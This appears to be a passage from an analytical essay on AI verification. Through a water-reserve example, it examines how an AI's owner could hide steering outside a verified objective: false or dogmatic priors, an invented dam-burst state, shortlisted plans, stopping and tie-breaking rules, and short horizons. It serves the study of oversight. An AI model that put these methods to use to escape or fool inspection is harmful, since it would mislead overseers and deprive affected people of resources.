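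New evidence does not help distinguish the false belief from the weighted objective either. Karni and Schmeidler point out that two such descriptions of an agent still lead to the same choices after both are updated on the same evidence. Suppose a forecast arrives that is three times as likely before a drought in B as before a drought in A. The AI with the false prior started with odds of 7 to 3 on a drought in A and now has odds of 7 to 9, a probability of about 0.44, so it splits the reserve. The AI with true odds and a weighted objective started with odds of 3 to 7 and now has odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying by the weight of 5.4 gives 7 to 9 again, so it also splits the reserve. An honest AI would now put the chance of a drought in A at one in eight and send everything to B. The forecast has partly corrected the false prior, but whether evidence would eventually correct it fully depends on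 how A built it.

### Armstrong's version for AI design

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* (2015) proposes using the exchange rule deliberately, to make an AI act as if some event X were more likely than it is. Armstrong thought it dangerous to give the AI a false belief, partly because the belief might not last. He would leave the AI's beliefs alone and double its utility in every outcome where X happens. The AI then chooses as if the odds of X had doubled. Multiplying utility by zero in those outcomes makes the AI act as if X were impossible.

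In the discussion under *Utility vs Probability*, a reader asked Armstrong for a case in which changing an AI's probabilities and changing its utility function led to different outcomes. The reader argued that if there was none, one method could hardly be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong answered that changing one probability means adjusting all the related ones to keep them consistent, whereas a change to the utility function is consistent from the start. He added that he was not sure there was any difference between changing a prior and changing the utility. The reader replied that a standard way to keep the probabilities consistent is to raise the probability of every world in which X is true by the same factor. This has the same effect as showing the AI evidence for X.

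Armstrong's designer moves a distortion from the beliefs into the utility function, where it seems safer. Country A has reason to use the same rule in reverse and move the distortion into the beliefs, because B inspects the utility function.

The two methods do differ when the AI can influence the event. Suppose a treaty requires an even split of the reserve, and the AI's only remaining choice is whether to seed clouds, which decides where the drought strikes. The split supplies 70,000 people in either case. An AI that weights everyone equally has no reason to prefer one drought to the other, whatever it believes about the weather. An AI with the 5.4 weighting scores a drought in A at about 381 and a drought in B at 70, so it steers the drought toward A.

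Suppose the same AI instead counts the people who fall short of a full supply of 100,000. The score is −30 in either drought, which is equivalent to the head count before any weighting. With the weighting, a drought in A scores about −163 and a drought in B scores −30, so the AI steers the drought away from A. The zero point now determines what the AI does because the AI can affect the weather. When it couldn't, only the gaps between actions within each drought mattered, and the choice of zero point didn't change those.

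Armstrong's remedy is to add a constant to the utility in one of the two cases, so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not X happens and has no motive to interfere. To set the constant, the designer has to know the AI's own probabilities, and so can no longer work on the utility function alone. The remedy also doesn't cover everything that may happen before X is settled. If X is a coin landing heads, and someone the AI dislikes bets on the coin, the AI will care how it lands once the bet is made.

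The economist Jacques Drèze saw this difference as a way to identify beliefs. If the agent's actions change the probabilities, the multiplier q(s)/p(s) varies from one action to the next, and a single set of weights on states can no longer reproduce every choice. Baccelli proves that only one account of the agent's beliefs remains if its actions can produce at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that the utility weights do not change with the action. Under the same assumption, he shows that some agents reveal their beliefs without influencing anything, such as an agent that judges each action by the worst of several priors. The problem remains unsolved for an agent that simply maximises expected utility and cannot affect which state occurs, such as A's AI, which allocates water but does not influence where the rain falls.

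### What no prior can do

The exchange rule works less well in reverse. Jessica Taylor explained why in a comment on *Utility vs Probability*. Her agent faces several possible worlds, receives some evidence about which one it is in, and chooses between two actions. Taylor shows that a list of numbers, one for each world, determines how the agent responds to evidence. Each number is the world's prior probability multiplied by how much more utility the first action gives in that world than the second. Two agents with the same list make the same choice after seeing the same evidence.

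Changing the prior can rescale each number on the list, but it cannot change a number's sign, because probabilities are never negative. If two utility functions disagree about which action is better in some world, no change of belief can make an agent with one imitate an agent with the other, unless both agents give that world a probability of zero. Suppose officials in A secretly want the reserve withheld to put pressure on B. Their preference disagrees with the head count in both droughts, so they could not get a head-counting AI to withhold the reserve by adjusting the odds of the two droughts.

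A change of utility can copy a change of belief only if the outcomes show which world the agent was in, because Taylor's utility function scores only outcomes. If an outcome is just the number of people supplied, supplying 100,000 people in A's drought is the same outcome as supplying 100,000 in B's. No utility function over head counts could then make an AI with the true odds respond to every forecast as the AI with the false prior does. The algebra requires enough distinct outcomes to allow a separate adjustment for each world. Taylor had this backwards, expecting the condition to hold in most practical cases because there would be more possible worlds than outcomes.

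Strict dominance sets the exact limit for a single choice among finitely many actions. If the payoffs are fixed, an action is best under some belief if and only if it is not strictly dominated. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, traces this result to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1940s and to the game theorist David Pearce, who rediscovered it in 1984. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) also credits Douglas Bernheim, who proved it independently that same year. Pearce and Bernheim were studying beliefs about what an opponent will do. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) applies the theorem to a single agent that does not know the state of the world, like the AI with the reserve.

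Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some mix of actions does better than a given action in every state, the mix also does better on average, whatever the probabilities of the states.

For the other half, Battigalli uses a theorem of John von Neumann's. Take any action and imagine a contest over it. A challenger picks a mix of actions and tries to outdo it, while a defender picks the probabilities of the states and tries to keep the challenger's gain as small as possible. Call the gain D. If the defender moves first and can hold D to zero or below, the defender has found a belief under which the action is best. If the challenger moves first and can make D positive in every state, the challenger has found a mix that strictly dominates the action. Von Neumann proved that the order of moves makes no difference to the result:

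smallest over beliefs of (largest D over mixes) = largest over mixes of (smallest D over states)

If no mix of other actions strictly dominates an action, that action is best under at least one belief.

For the reserve, the theorem confirms that an AI with the verified payoffs can never withhold the water. Every other action strictly dominates withholding, so withholding is not best at any odds of drought. Each of the other three actions is best for some prior, as the bands above show.

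A mix of alternatives can rule out an action even when no single alternative does. Suppose the engineers find that the reserve cannot be split, and A proposes a rationing plan that supplies 58,000 people whichever country the drought strikes. A shipment to A does worse than the plan if the drought strikes B, and a shipment to B does worse if it strikes A, so neither dominates it. But tossing a coin between the two shipments supplies an average of 60,000 people in either drought. The plan is therefore strictly dominated, and no belief about the drought can make it the best choice. This holds even if the AI never tosses a coin, because whatever odds it believes, at least one of the two shipments has an expected supply of 60,000 people or more.

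If the plan supplied 62,000 people, the theorem would no longer rule it out. But the plan would be best only for an AI that put the chance of drought in A between 0.475 and 0.525, so we could infer the AI's prior almost exactly from that choice.

Fixed payoffs restrict the AI even more when it receives forecasts. With ten possible forecasts and four actions, there were about a million possible policies. Suppose B has also verified the payoffs and how often each forecast comes before each kind of drought. The forecasts can then be ordered from the strongest evidence of a drought in B to the strongest evidence of a drought in A. Whatever the AI's prior, its estimate of the chance of drought in A rises along that order, so its choices can only change from sending the water to B, to splitting it, to sending it to A. If no two forecasts are equally strong evidence, at most 66 of the million policies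 do this. The prior determines where the AI switches from one action to the next. One of the 66 policies is to send the water to A after every forecast, and the AI would follow it if its prior were close enough to certainty of a drought in A.

### When the world model is free as well

All these limits assume that the AI uses the payoffs in the table. If A can also falsify the world model, it can add a state missing from the table. Suppose the AI believes that the dam may be too weak to survive any release of water. A burst dam would cut off the water supply of 500,000 people, so it scores −500 on the head count.

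| Action | Drought in A | Drought in B | Any release bursts the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to A | 100 | 20 | −500 |
| Send to B | 20 | 100 | −500 |
| Split | 70 | 70 | −500 |
| Withhold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Withholding is now the best action in one state, so no other action strictly dominates it. Let r be the AI's believed chance of a burst, and suppose the AI has the correct odds of drought if there is no burst. The best release has an expected value of 76 × (1 − r) − 500 × r, or 76 − 576r. This is less than 10, the value of withholding, when r is greater than 66/576, or about 11.5%. Above that threshold, an AI that wants to supply as many people as possible will keep the water behind the dam.

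If the true chance of a burst were one in a thousand, the exchange rule would put this distortion at about 130, meaning the AI would behave as if outcomes in which the dam is weak counted about 130 times as heavily as the rest. If the dam were certain to hold, the rule would give no number, because it would require dividing by zero. To an outside observer, the AI might simply look careful about dam safety.

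The larger the disaster an AI imagines, the less likely it has to think the disaster is to act on it. If a burst would cut off 5 million people, the AI will withhold the water if it believes the chance of a burst is 1.3%. If a burst would cut off 50 million, a chance of only about 0.13%, or one in 750, is enough. Few inspectors could say with confidence that such an estimate was too high for a rare engineering failure.

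A false belief about engineering can also lead the AI to send the water to A, even when its odds of drought are correct. Suppose the AI thinks the gate on B's side may fail whenever water passes through it, causing the same loss of 500. Both the full shipment to B and the split use that gate. Once the AI puts the chance of failure above 5.6%, it values both options at less than 44 and sends everything to A. B's hydrologists would not find this error by checking the AI's drought forecast.

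If nothing constrains A's world model, any action can be the best one by A's objective. The model only has to predict that this action supplies 100,000 people and every other action supplies nobody. In the discussion under *Utility vs Probability*, a reader asked whether an agent with different values could always be described as pursuing the correct goal under false beliefs. Armstrong thought this would not be easy. He wrote that an agent that maximises a complicated utility function could not be turned into one that minimises it "without redefining the entire universe". That may be true of an agent that acts everywhere, but a single false belief about the dam is enough to reverse the behaviour of an AI that controls one reservoir.

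The table shows what remains possible in the original example as B verifies more. The planner is honest in every row, and the dam is in fact sound.

| Verified in addition to the objective | Actions the AI might take | Lowest true expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | 10 |
| The table of consequences | Send to A, send to B, split | 44 |
| The table and the prior | Send to B | 76 |

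A verified objective alone rules out only the choice of an action that the AI expects to do worse than another, so the AI could still take any action, depending on its beliefs. A verified table of consequences also rules out strictly dominated actions, which in this example saves at least 34,000 people in the worst case.

To get that benefit, B has to confirm the AI's complete list of states, because one extra column in the AI's table made withholding possible again. An accurate list may still not exclude much, because real dams sometimes fail. A good world model would include that column with a small probability, so withholding would not be strictly dominated even in an AI with no faults. B would then also need a limit on the probabilities. If B could confirm that the AI puts the chance of a burst below 10.5%, it could exclude withholding again, whatever the AI believed about the drought,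 because the split alone would be worth more than 10.

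## Would a skewed prior survive learning, and what would it cost its owner?

B cannot check the AI's prior, but experience may correct a false one. Each year the AI sees which country the drought strikes. If it is usually B, an AI that learns will lower its estimate of the chance that drought strikes A, and the distortion will shrink. The more firmly the AI holds the false belief, the longer this takes, and some false beliefs are never corrected.

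### How many years of weather it takes

Suppose the AI now allocates the reserve every year, and drought strikes A in exactly 30% of years and B in the rest. The AI has to learn this frequency from the record. Statisticians often represent such a belief by a *Beta prior*, which works like a count of imagined past observations. An AI with a Beta(7, 3) prior starts as though it had already seen ten years, seven with a drought in A and three with a drought in B. Each real year adds one to the matching count. After n years, the AI puts the chance of a drought in A at

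(7 + 0.3n) / (10 + n)

The AI still switches from A to splitting when its estimate falls to 0.625, and from splitting to B at 0.375. A Beta(70, 30) prior starts at the same estimate of 0.7 but carries as much weight as a hundred imagined years of data.

| Prior | Years until the AI splits the reserve | Years until it sends the reserve to B | Total shortfall against an honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
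| Beta(7, 3) | 3 | 44 | 342,000 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 24 | 434 | 3.2 million |

The last column gives the average total number of people who go without water, counting 32,000 for each year the shipments go to A and 6,000 for each year they are split.

The waiting time follows a simple rule:

years = imagined years × (starting estimate − threshold) / (threshold − true frequency)

With ten times as many imagined years, the AI therefore takes ten times as long to reach the right choice. The second stage is slow because the true frequency of 0.3 is close to the threshold of 0.375. If drought struck A in only 10% of years, the AI with the Beta(7, 3) prior would make the right choice after 12 years instead of 44.

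An inspector who knew only that the AI puts the chance at 0.7 could not distinguish these two priors. B would need the whole distribution to know how long the error would last.

A could also build a prior that excludes the true frequency. If the prior assigns no probability to any frequency below 0.4, the AI's estimate will fall toward 0.4 and stay there, and the AI will split the reserve every year. B could spot this exclusion if it saw the prior. But a prior can be impossible to correct with evidence even if it excludes no frequencies.

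### A prior that no evidence moves

Leike and Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a *universal prior*, which gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. It then updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

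In Leike and Hutter's theorem, rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π and any threshold ε above zero, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one π prescribes, as long as AIXI has followed π so far and the expected value of continuing with π is above ε. They call this the *dogmatic prior* because fear of "hell", a reward of zero forever, makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

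The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the average of all the environments weighted by their probabilities. Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π and pays zero forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

These weights add up to less than one, which the framework allows. Rescaled to add up to one, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell.

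Evidence can shift probability between two hypotheses only if they predict it differently. ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so the weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long the agent runs. Following π is worth more than ε under both hypotheses. Deviating is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π and never makes the observation that would prove ν false.

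A much smaller version would work on the reserve. Suppose A gives the AI the correct odds of drought and two hypotheses about the supply system. Under the first, the table of payoffs is right. Under the second, the table is right only while the AI sends everything to A, and any other allocation permanently destroys the system. Sending the reserve to A supplies 44,000 people a year under both. Switching to B supplies 76,000 a year under the first and nobody under the second. If the AI gives the second hypothesis a probability above 42%, switching supplies fewer than 44,000 people a year in expectation, so the AI keeps sending the water to A, and no amount of weather data would change its mind about the supply system.

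The worse the chosen policy is, the more firmly the AI must hold the false belief to follow it. To make this AI withhold the water every year, A would have to raise the probability of the second hypothesis above 87%. Similarly, the threshold in the theorem means that a dogmatic AIXI deviates from π only when it expects so little reward from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, it cannot escape even in that way. A corollary shows that for any policy π, some universal prior makes π the only optimal policy for the agent's whole lifetime. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has positive expected value after each of them, so one can set ε below the smallest of those values. For an agent that discounts an endless future, a suitable prior brings its total reward arbitrarily close to π's in every environment.

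Assuming that the AI is competent does not protect B here, because a dogmatic AIXI plans perfectly. Leike and Hutter also examine a well-known measure of machine intelligence, the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior. A policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum under some prior.

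B might demand that the AI use a natural prior. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one and report that an earlier attempt to find one failed. Limiting the prior's complexity would not help much either, because the rigged prior needs only a fixed overhead plus enough extra code to specify π and ε, and "always send the water to A" is a very short policy.

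### Who escapes the dogmatic prior

The theorem describes an ideal Bayesian agent whose owner can choose any universal prior. Nobody can run AIXI because it is not computable, and the owner of a neural network does not write down its prior over environments. Still, Leike and Hutter say the problem affects Bayesian agents in general if the owner can reweight the prior freely. A program with the two hypotheses about the reserve would run on an ordinary laptop. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically under π but punishes any deviation, then puts most of the weight on the twins. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI may never come to act optimally.

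Some agents do well despite a skewed prior. In a prediction task, an agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds whatever its prior, because it ignores later punishment. A Bayesian agent also ends up acting optimally if it can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead over time.

The second exception shows why the imagined punishment has to be permanent. Take the AI that thought any release of water might burst the dam, and suppose that after a burst, 500,000 people would lose their supply once and there would be no water left to distribute. If the AI plans for one year, it withholds the water if it thinks the chance of a burst is above 11.5%. If it plans for ten years, that threshold rises to 52%, because one safe release would show that it can supply 76,000 people in each of the other nine. But if 500,000 people would also lose their supply in every later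 year, the threshold stays at 11.5% however far ahead the AI plans.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. The remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would choose to. They cite BayesExp, described by Tor Lattimore in 2013, as an agent that does this. Its average performance over time converges to the best possible in every computable environment, whatever universal prior it starts with.

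However, this remedy is dangerous because BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful. An agent can also meet this standard of performance by falling into a trap, because once its actions make no difference, every action is optimal. At the reservoir, an exploring AI would at some point open a gate that it expected to wreck the water supply. If it was right, the result would be a disaster for both countries. Testing the gate in a simulator would not show whether the AI was right, because a simulated gate behaves as its programmers assumed it would.

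### Superstitions that patient people keep

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes between passive learning, where we see the consequences of what we do anyway, and active learning, which requires trying something else. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, everyone is right about what they see but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

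Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked in *Superstition and Rational Learning* which false beliefs survive when people are rational, patient and willing to experiment. Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The rule relied on a belief that the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent. Teaching that lightning strikes criminals would have been simpler, because it requires no judges or witnesses.

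The belief about lightning would not last, because young people would try a few crimes, notice that lightning struck them no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. To test the belief about the river, someone has to make a false accusation, which they can do only after a crime. Such chances are rare as long as the law deters crime. An accuser would then wait years to use what they had learned, so even a patient one has little reason to take the risk. According to the working version of *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005), false beliefs can survive if they concern events two or more steps away from what people normally do.

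The dogmatic prior still keeps an agent from taking even a single step off its usual path, because the agent expects that step to lose it everything forever. Fudenberg and Levine's young criminals, by contrast, risk a limited loss and can use what they learn for the rest of their lives.

So A could protect a false belief by making the imagined penalty permanent, or by choosing a belief that matters only in rare situations. Suppose an emergency tunnel to B is useful only when drought strikes both countries, about once in forty years, and the AI wrongly believes that the tunnel leaks. Testing the tunnel would use up water now for a benefit about forty years away. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the AI would value that benefit at about an eighth of what it would be worth today.

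### What the owner pays

A false belief also affects decisions the AI's owner wants it to get right. Suppose A's farm ministry uses the AI's drought forecast to decide whether to import grain each year. The imports cost $10 million and save $25 million if there is a drought. At the true drought probability of 0.3, the expected saving is $7.5 million, so A should not buy. If the AI believes the probability is 0.7, the expected saving appears to be $17.5 million, so A buys every year and loses an average of $2.5 million each time.

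A could keep a second, unskewed forecast for its own use, but then two of its systems would give different forecasts for the same weather. The odds of drought are also linked to snowfall, river levels and crop yields. If A changes only the drought forecast, the AI will predict frequent droughts alongside normal snow and rivers, and anyone who compares the forecasts can notice the mismatch. If A changes the related beliefs too, more of its decisions go wrong. In either case the AI looks less competent than it should. If the chance of drought in A really were 0.7, a decade with three or fewer droughts would occur only about 1% of the time.

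It is hard to say how much biased beliefs harm the agent that holds them in practice, and the nearest evidence concerns company managers. One study of mergers found that overoptimistic chief executives overpaid for the firms they bought and made deals that destroyed value. *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* fitted an economic model to managers' forecasts, which reacted too little to new information. It found large biases that significantly distorted investment but reduced the firms' value only slightly. Neither result concerns a deliberate error, and an agent that could choose its error would presumably choose one that did it less harm.

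Competition may not remove the error either. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) analyzes a model in which each generation learns from the data the last one produced, and views of the world spread if they lead to better actions. A false view can persist against one that fits the data better if the better-fitting view leads to worse actions. An owner who keeps whichever version of its AI performs best could therefore preserve a false belief without intending to.

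### Owners who want a biased agent

Economists have long argued that an owner may gain by appointing someone who has mistaken beliefs. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a threat may be more credible if someone with different preferences has to carry it out.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved a general version in *What to maximize if you must*. In almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player. A small distortion moves the player only slightly from the best choice, where payoffs are nearly flat, so the direct loss is negligible, but the effect of the opponent's reaction generally is not. Heifetz and colleagues note that the result also covers owners who hire a delegate with different preferences from their own.

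One of their examples is overconfidence. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's price is 100 minus its own output minus half its rival's. With accurate managers, both firms produce 40 and earn 1,600. If the first firm instead hires a manager who overestimates its price by 5, and the rival knows this, the manager produces 42.7, the rival cuts back to 39.3, and the first firm earns 1,607. If the rival does not know and keeps producing 40, the manager produces 42.5 and the first firm earns only 1,594.

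The gain in this example comes entirely from the rival's reaction, so the rival has to know about the bias. Heifetz and colleagues mostly assume that players observe each other's distortions perfectly. They give an example in which distortions can also survive when players observe them with some error, but they cite related models in which undistorted players do best when nobody can observe preferences. A therefore gains nothing from a false belief that it hides from B. A could gain by announcing the belief, because B might dig its own wells and stop asking for a share if it knew that the AI would always send the water to A. But B's inspectors would then know about the false belief and could object to it.

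*Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010) gives a different reason why a hidden bias can still be profitable. In its model, two firms spend on research to cut their costs, and the firm with the lower costs takes the whole market. Their managers care only about winning, so they tend to spend more on research than the owners would like. A manager who wrongly believes that the firm already has a cost advantage spends less. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, both firms hire such managers.

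Englmaier presents this as commitment in Schelling's sense and assumes that firms can observe how optimistic a manager is. But in his equations each manager's spending depends only on that manager's own belief, and the rival manager does not react to it. The false belief helps the owner because it offsets a goal of the manager's that the owner does not share. Englmaier adds that choosing an optimist may be useful where regulation prevents a firm from changing its managers' incentives. Country A is in a similar position, because inspection has fixed the AI's objective but left A free to choose its beliefs. The false belief can offset the objective without B knowing about it, and A would prefer that B did not know.

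Other models differ on which owners would hire biased managers. *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment* (Englmaier and Reisinger, 2014) finds that owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete on price or on quantity. *Biased Managers and Endogenous Delegation* (Choi, 2025) finds that when firms compete on price and managers misjudge demand, there are equilibria in which only one firm delegates. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) shows that distorted beliefs about an opponent's strategy can persist when each side's distortion is the best response to the other's. These are theoretical results about when a bias would be advantageous, and they don't show that firms choose biased managers on purpose.

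### Errors that cost little and last

The false drought forecast is a poor choice for A, because it can be checked against the weather every year and much of A's economy depends on the forecast. An error about a rare disaster would serve A better. Suppose an earthquake that struck while water was flowing to B would cut off 5 million people. The true chance of an earthquake is one in 1,000 a year, and an AI that knew this would still send the reserve to B. A gives its AI a Beta(2, 98) prior, which initially puts the chance at 2%. Although it has the correct odds of drought, this AI sends everything to A until 218 years have passed without an earthquake.

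That prior rests on a hundred imagined years, as does the Beta(70, 30) prior on drought, which began to give way after 24 years. B's seismologists could hardly disprove the 2% from the historical record, because at that rate fifty years would still pass without an earthquake more than a third of the time. Geological evidence could correct the estimate sooner. Few of the AI's other decisions would depend on the estimate, so the error would not harm A much elsewhere.

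An error about an action the AI never takes can last even longer. The AI that wrongly expects disaster if it opens the gate on B's side will never open it, so it will never discover the mistake. No other decision depends on the gate, so the belief does A no harm elsewhere. B could still refute it by having an engineer open the gate once. That test would not refute the dogmatic version, in which disaster follows only when the AI itself departs from its routine, but A would find it much harder to pass that version off as an honest mistake about engineering.

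## What can be steered through the planner when objective and beliefs are honest?

Suppose B's inspector has now verified the beliefs of A's AI as well. The AI scores outcomes by the head count, uses the correct table of consequences, and puts the chance of a drought in A at 0.3. Country A can still get the water by changing the planner. Every planner in the table below uses these figures.

| Planner | What the AI does | True expected value |
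|---|---|---|
| Compares all four actions by expected value | Send to B | 76 |
| Considers only sending to A and withholding | Send to A | 44 |
| Takes the first plan worth at least 40, starting with A | Send to A | 44 |
| Takes the action with the best worst case | Split | 70 |
| Takes the action with the highest best case, and the first on the list in a tie | Send to A | 44 |
| Considers only withholding | Withhold | 10 |

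A could not produce the result in the last row with a false prior alone, because withholding is strictly dominated, so no prior makes it the best action. A planner can still choose it if it never evaluates the better actions.

### Which plans the AI considers

A planner has to propose plans, a step called *candidate generation*, before it can compare them. If it proposes only sending to A and withholding, the AI correctly calculates that the first supplies 44,000 people and the second 10,000. It then correctly picks the first, and a log of its reasoning would contain no false statement.

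A list of two would look suspicious when everyone knows there are four actions. A real reservoir offers far more choices. Even an AI that chooses among four actions every month for two years has 4²⁴ possible plans, or about 281 trillion, and would need about nine years to check them all at a million a second. Any practical planner works from a shortlist, so B can't object just because there is one and would have to find out what it tends to leave out.

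A planner can also leave out facts. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modeled drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. A driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and a car on ice has a 0.4 probability of slipping sideways. A driver who follows the best plan avoids both patches of ice. One with a moderate bias toward ignoring ice drives over the first patch, and one with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars. All three have the same objective. Similarly, A's AI could leave the pipeline to B out of the simplified picture it plans with, and an inspector who checked its stored figures for the pipeline would still find them accurate.

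### When it stops looking, and how it breaks ties

A *stopping rule* tells the planner when to stop searching. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough. With a threshold of 40, all three options are good enough, so the AI chooses whichever is listed first, whether that is sending the water to A, sending it to B or splitting it. A threshold above 44 would rule out the shipment to A, and one above 70 would leave only the shipment to B. A round threshold or an alphabetical list could therefore be used to take another country's water without looking designed for that purpose.

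Agents built on language models often favor whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models book hotels in 3,600 tasks, each given twice with the order of the hotels swapped. Five models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so anyone who controls the order of the list largely controls their bookings. Those five were all small, but larger models have a related problem. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market for AI shoppers and sellers, every model strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias toward early options in AI shoppers. Whoever controls the order benefits whether the models stop looking early or look at everything and still prefer the first option, and these experiments don't establish which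 they do.

A can also steer the planner through ties. Exact ties are rare in a head count, but a planner may reasonably ignore small differences because its estimates are rough. If it treats everything within 10% of the best plan as equal, splitting the reserve (70) ties with sending it to B (76), and the tie-breaking rule decides. Ties also arise when plans differ only in ways the objective doesn't measure. Water might reach B through a direct pipe or a canal across A's territory, and supply the same number of people either way. A rule that always picks the canal reduces nobody's water this year, but it lets A close the canal in a later dispute.

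Leike and Hutter, who constructed the dogmatic prior, also describe an extreme case, the *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, m. If the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, it is as if a hidden coin toss at each of those steps decided whether the action it chose or the opposite one takes effect. Each action then takes effect half the time whatever the agent chooses, so its choices make no difference to the rewards it expects, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines what it does.

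On the reserve, this would be like an AI that can open only valve A or valve B and thinks the labels are as likely to be swapped as correct. Opening either valve has an expected value of (44 + 76) / 2 = 60. If the AI breaks ties alphabetically, it always opens the valve marked A, and if the labels are correct, A always gets the water.

This trick uses the prior, so an inspector who had verified the AI's beliefs would catch it. Leike and Hutter call the construction unnatural. It requires a programming language with no programs of m bits or fewer, and it fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the prior stays fixed. But the same thing happens on a smaller scale with honest beliefs, as in the pipe and canal examples. An objective can guide a choice only if the AI expects the options to score differently.

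### How far ahead it looks

A planner's *horizon* is the period over which it adds up consequences. A short horizon could help A. Suppose the canal to B, the only route there, has silted up. This year the AI can send the water to A as before, or it can dredge the canal, which leaves enough water for only 30,000 people. Once the canal is clear, sending the reserve to B supplies 76,000 people a year again.

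| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to A twice | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| Dredge, then send to B | 30 | 76 | 106 |

A planner that looks two years ahead dredges the canal, but one that looks only one year ahead sends the water to A. The one-year planner faces the same choice every year, so it never dredges. Over ten years it supplies 440,000 people, counting each year separately, whereas dredging at once would have supplied 714,000. The AI's world model correctly predicts the benefits of dredging, but the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to count them.

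*Search depth*, the number of successive decisions the planner works through, can have the same effect. Suppose the planner counts both years but considers only plans that repeat one action. Sending the water to A twice gives 88 and dredging twice gives 60, so the planner again sends the water to A.

### Risk, evidence and causes

A planner more cautious than the textbook one might use *maximin*, which chooses the action with the best worst case. The worst case is 20 for a shipment to either country, 70 for splitting the reserve and 10 for withholding it, so this planner splits the reserve and supplies 6,000 fewer people on average than an honest AI would. Maximin ignores probabilities, so B gains nothing by verifying the 0.3.

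Maximin can do much more damage if the AI's list of possible states is thorough. Suppose any release really does have a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting the dam, which scores −500, and the AI knows this. Sending the water to B is still worth about 75. But every release now has a worst case of −500, so a maximin planner withholds the water. A no longer has to exaggerate the chance of a burst to make that happen.

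Planners also differ in how they treat the AI's own action. An AI using *causal decision theory* picks the action with the best expected effects. One using *evidential decision theory* picks the action that would be the best news, given everything that usually goes with it. Suppose human operators once ran the reserve using a good forecast that the AI does not receive. When they sent the water to A, A had a drought 95% of the time, and when they sent it to B, B had a drought 80% of the time. (This fits the overall rate of 0.3 if they chose A in two years out of fifteen.) If the AI treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it values a shipment to A at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 and a shipment to B at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.

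It therefore sends the water to A, which supplies only 44,000 people on average because the AI's choice is unrelated to the weather. A defender of evidential decision theory would object that the AI knows it has no forecast and should account for that before treating its choice as evidence. Whether the AI does this depends on its planner.

### Where does the planner end and the objective begin?

Some of these settings could instead be part of the objective. In the canal example, an objective that gives a person supplied next year less than about 44% of the weight of a person supplied this year has the same effect as a one-year horizon. If the objective is the square root of the number of people supplied, splitting the reserve scores 8.37 and sending it to B scores 8.34 on average, so the AI makes the same choice as a maximin planner. A stopping rule can also become part of the objective,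 as a penalty for considering more plans. If the penalty for considering one more plan equaled the penalty for leaving 40,000 people without water, an AI that had already found the shipment to A would be right to stop, because no other plan could improve on it by more than 32,000 people.

Researchers draw the line between objective, beliefs and planner in different places. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, include the horizon in the world model but treat short-sightedness as a fault in the planner. They also treat overconfidence as a planning fault, although they produce it by changing the probabilities the agent plans with, which we call a false belief. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers use nearly the same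 formula for agents whose choices look partly random. The economists attribute the randomness to rewards that only the agent can see, while the machine-learning researchers give the agent a preference for randomizing.

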